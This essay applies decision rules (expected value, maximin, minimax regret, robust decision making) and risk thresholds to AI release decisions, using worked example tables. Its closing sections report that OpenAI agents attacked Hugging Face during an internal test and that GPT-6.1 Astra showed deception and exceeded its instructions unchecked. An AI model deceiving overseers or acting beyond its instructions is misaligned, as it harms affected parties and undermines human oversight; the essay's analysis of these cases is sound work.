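Anthropic now also works with SecureBio and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators could catch more mistakes, but a developer could also give the most access to whichever ones ask the easiest questions. Bond issuers that shopped for credit ratings still had to get a grade on a familiar scale. Without agreed standards for AI evaluations, a developer can also influence what the evaluator examines, and a review can be accurate about everything it covers but leave out the main danger.

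## How should a developer decide when no probability can be trusted?

A developer may have to decide whether to release an AI system, release it gradually or hold it back, even though well-informed people's estimates of its danger differ a hundredfold. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, but applying them to the same facts can lead to different decisions.

### Ellsberg's urn

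The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Savage thought a rational person could always do this, even with no record of past cases. Daniel Ellsberg devised a thought experiment in which many people don't want to follow this rule.

EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes a version in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A player chooses to bet on either red or black, and wins $100 if the next ball is that color. Most people bet on red. The player then chooses between two more bets with the same prize, one that wins if the ball is red or yellow and one that wins if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, because they know this covers 60 of the 90 balls.

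No set of probabilities justifies both choices. Betting on red over black makes sense only if red is more likely than black. In the second choice, yellow wins under either bet, so betting on black or yellow makes sense only if black is more likely than red.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are deliberate. Many reasonable people stand by them after seeing that they conflict with Savage's axioms, and Ellsberg reported that Savage had once been among them. These people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen.

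Their behaviour doesn't prove them right, but they are responding to the quality of the evidence, which a single probability leaves out. A one-in-three chance is the same number whether it comes from counting the balls or from knowing nothing about the mix.

### One release under four rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full release of an AI system is worth $10 billion, a staged release that starts with a few customers is worth $7 billion, and withholding the system is worth $0. A catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The experts agree only that its probability under full release, p, is between 0.0001 and 0.01, and that staging would cut it tenfold. In billions of dollars, the expected value is 10 − 2,000p for full release and 7 − 200p for staged release.

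| Option | If p is 0.0001 | If p is 0.001 | If p is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9.8 | 8 | −10 |
| Staged release | 6.98 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that relies on a single best guess of 0.001 chooses full release, by 8 to 6.8. The choice flips at about 0.0017, or 1 in 600. So the developer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 600, but that threshold is well inside the range that the experts can't narrow.

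Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald applied an early version to situations in which nobody knows anything about the probabilities. Here it would lead to withholding, because either kind of release could end in catastrophe, however unlikely. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a milder version. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability they consider reasonable, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −10 for full release, 5 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so this rule leads to staged release.

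The same rule explains the choices of Ellsberg's players. The urn might contain no black balls, so the lowest expected value of a bet on black is $0, while a bet on red is worth $33. In the second choice, a bet on black or yellow is worth $67, but a bet on red or yellow might be worth only $33.

In 1951 Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Savage calculated it for each outcome, but a developer can also calculate it from the expected values in the table. If p is 0.0001, full release is best, and the regret is 2.82 for staging and 9.8 for withholding. If p is 0.01, staging is best, and the regret is 15 for full release and 5 for withholding. The largest regrets are therefore 15 for full release, 2.82 for staging and 9.8 for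 withholding, so a developer following the rule would choose staging.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out robust decision making in 2003 for policies whose effects last for decades. Analysts use a computer to test a candidate plan in many possible futures, without first agreeing on probabilities, and look for the conditions under which it does badly. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

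A small version of that search varies one more assumption in the example, whether staging reduces the danger at all.

| p under full release | Effect of staging on p | Full release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Cuts it tenfold | 9.8 | 6.98 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | None | 9.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | Cuts it tenfold | 8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | None | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Cuts it tenfold | −10 | 5 | 0 |
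| 0.01 | None | −10 | −13 | 0 |

Staging comes within 3 of the best option in every row but the last, where it is worth −13. If the developer can't rule out that row, maximin and minimax regret both switch from staging to withholding. For maximin to favor staging again, the developer must know that staging cuts the danger by at least a factor of 2.9. For minimax regret, a cut of only about 16% is enough.

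Lempert and colleagues would treat the last row as a flaw to fix. Suppose spending another 1 on monitoring and a way to shut off access would guarantee at least a fourfold cut. Staging would then be worth at least 6 − 5, or 1, even in the worst future, and would again be the maximin choice. The cut would be hard to guarantee, and the developer would have to test whether the safeguards achieve it.

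### Caution and its critics

The economist John Harsanyi complained in 1975 that someone who followed maximin would turn down a good job in another city because the plane might crash on the way there. This is a strong argument against Wald's version but a weak one against Gilboa and Schmeidler's, because airlines have long safety records. When everyone accepts the same probability, their set of probabilities contains one number and their rule gives the same answer as expected value.

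Their version is more vulnerable to disputes over which probabilities belong in the set. In the example, only the highest one affects the choice. Maximin chooses full release if it is below 0.17%, staging if it is between 0.17% and 3.5%, and withholding if it is higher. One adviser who persuades the others to take 5% seriously can therefore stop the release, even if everyone else thinks 0.01% is far more likely. A developer that wants to release can just as easily argue that the adviser's figure is unreasonable. Supporters of maximin reply that it at least makes people argue openly about the range, while a best guess depends on similar judgments that stay hidden.

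Minimax regret takes both ends of the range into account, but its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available, even if the first two stay the same. Suppose the highest probability were 0.0095 and staging were impossible. The largest regret would be 9 for full release and 9.8 for withholding, so the rule would favour full release. If staging became possible, the largest regret for full release would rise to 14.1, and withholding would rank above it.

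Defenders of expected value have a good answer to the objection that a best guess hides how weak it is. They say a careful person averages over the possible probabilities instead of picking the middle one. If 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 seem equally likely, their average is 0.0037. At that probability, staging is worth 6.26 and full release only 2.6, so staging has the higher expected value too.

Spreading belief across the three figures also shows the value of further evidence. A developer that treats 0.001 as settled has no reason to pay for another test. A developer that gives the three figures equal weight would gain from a test that showed which one was right, because it could then choose full release under the first two and staging under the third. Its average result would be 7.6, which is 1.34 more than without the test, so it should be willing to pay up to 1.34 for the test.

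But the equal weights are also a guess. Someone who gave the three figures weights of 80%, 15% and 5% would get an average of about 0.0007 and choose full release. No evidence shows which weights are right, so people would disagree about the weights instead of the probability.

Ellsberg suggested taking a weighted average of an option's value under the best estimate and its value in the worst case. With a best estimate of 0.001, the developer should choose staging if it gives the worst case more than about 7% of the weight. Almost any doubt about the best estimate therefore favours staging, provided that staging works.

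In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the maximin rule generally bad for regulators but attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would often give the same answer, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of prevention. The rule is also attractive when extreme outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones, and when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. New technologies can also bring "miracles", which are as hard to predict as catastrophes.

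These conditions support staging in the example better than withholding, because staging gives up at most 3 compared with full release, while withholding gives up as much as 9.8. The conditions also explain why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about maximin. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases thinks delay loses much more than someone who expects slightly better office software does.

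The value of 0 for withholding is also questionable. If a rival would release a similar system with fewer precautions, withholding has a bad worst case too. But a company can use that argument to excuse almost anything, and if every company did, each would take more risk because it expected the others to.

None of the four rules covers the unlisted events that concern Carpenter and colleagues. Even a developer who uses maximin guards only against the dangers that somebody has listed.

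### Limits set in advance

Most AI developers decide in advance which test result would worry them and what they will do if they see it, rather than basing a release on calculations like these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the quantities that developers could use to define such limits.

| Limit on | Strength and weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
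| Computing power used in training | Easy to measure early, but a very rough guide to risk | Picking out AI systems that need closer study |
| Capability | Testable, but harm also depends on attackers and defences | Main trigger for safeguards or a pause |
| Risk (likelihood and severity of harm) | The right quantity, but estimates are unreliable | Helping to decide where to set capability limits |

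Risk thresholds are common in other industries. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable if a plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Dutch nuclear rules are especially strict about large accidents. They allow an accident that kills 10 people a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but one that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times less likely, at 1 in a billion.

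Copying another industry's risk limit would not settle what limit AI should have. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators would also have to choose which harms to count, over what period, and what baseline to compare them with.

The best argument for a risk threshold is that it forces a company to say how much risk is too much before it sees the risk estimate. Otherwise the company can decide that whatever estimate it gets is acceptable. A threshold also lets a company compare unlike dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units.

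But a fixed threshold gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Moody's had a limit for Aaa ratings and still rated CDOs far too leniently. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of a scenario, so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate. They also think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because the public would bear most of the harm.

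Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its AI system must not cause more than one additional virus outbreak in 1,000 years. It expects ten attempts a year and uses the invented figures from the earlier event tree: 10% for getting past the safeguards, 50% for not being stopped in time and 20% for causing an outbreak. If AI raises a novice's chance of finishing the work by x, the additional number of outbreaks a year is

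10 × 0.10 × x × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.1x

To keep this below 0.001, x must be less than one percentage point. This limit is a capability threshold because it concerns what people can do with the system's help. It is also very hard to test. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%, and the trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. In practice, the company would have to use an easier test, such as questions about laboratory problems, and set the limit low enough to allow for the difference between the two tests.

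A capability threshold still depends on a probability, because someone has to judge that systems below the threshold are safe enough, and that judgment relies on a risk model even if nobody writes one down. The advantage is that the developer makes the judgment once, in advance, and other people can then check whether a system has crossed the threshold.

How far below the danger point the line should be depends on which mistake is worse. In the release example, full release is worse than staging by 15 when p is 0.01, while staging is worse than full release by only 2.82 when p is 0.0001. If those were the only two possibilities, the developer should choose full release only if it was at least 84% sure that p was 0.0001. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin the more serious and irreversible the harm.

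### Commitments triggered by tests

The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky has promoted "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take certain precautions or stop if an AI system shows a certain dangerous capability. Several companies have adopted versions of the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready among the features that such policies share. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a system that reaches the High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For systems that reach the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

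OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. It also describes stronger monitoring and security that would affect the pace of OpenAI's work. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirms the rating. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

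The phrase "sufficiently minimized" still leaves much to judgment, because the commitment specifies when OpenAI must act but not how much risk may remain afterwards. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues listed setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk as unsolved problems, so the field has not settled the question that Koessler and colleagues raised two years earlier.

Commitments can also fail under competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI calls for common thresholds. At each one, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. In the example, a shared rule would bring the value of withholding closer to 0, because no rival could release a similar system in the meantime. The proposal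 doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the checks.

### Staging and reversibility

In June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). As with self-driving cars, a staged release works best when small harms come before large ones and the developer can still stop the release.

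Whether a developer can withdraw an AI system depends on how it released the system. A company that runs the system on its own computers can cut off access within hours. If it publishes the system's weights, the numbers that make the system work, anyone can keep a copy. Thieves who steal the weights can also keep a copy. A decision to withhold the system is usually easier to reverse because the developer can release it later, though it can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

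A staged public release also cannot prevent harm that happens before it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when the number of customers was irrelevant. This matches the last row of the example, in which staging has no effect on the danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore starts earlier, with isolated environments during research. It then describes alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a system, and further protections when the public does.

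### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the system "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

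OpenAI's public reasons for holding the system back included no probability of catastrophe. OpenAI compared the system's behaviour with a standard and found that the behaviour fell short. That was probably enough for this decision. Nobody knows how often deception in a test leads to serious harm in use, and OpenAI would have had to release the system to get a reliable figure. The decision was also fairly easy to reverse. AISI has since published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI probably lost some time and revenue but not the whole value of its work.

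The case also shows that capability thresholds can miss some problems. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its propensity to deceive and to exceed its instructions, not a new level of skill, so a developer that tested only what its systems could do would have had no reason to stop.

Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how strict the standard was, how far the system fell short, or whether an earlier system with similar behaviour had passed. A company can quietly lower an unpublished standard, much as Moody's quietly loosened its Aaa target. If OpenAI published the tests, the pass mark and each system's score, other people could check whether it applied the same standard every time, without first having to agree on a probability.
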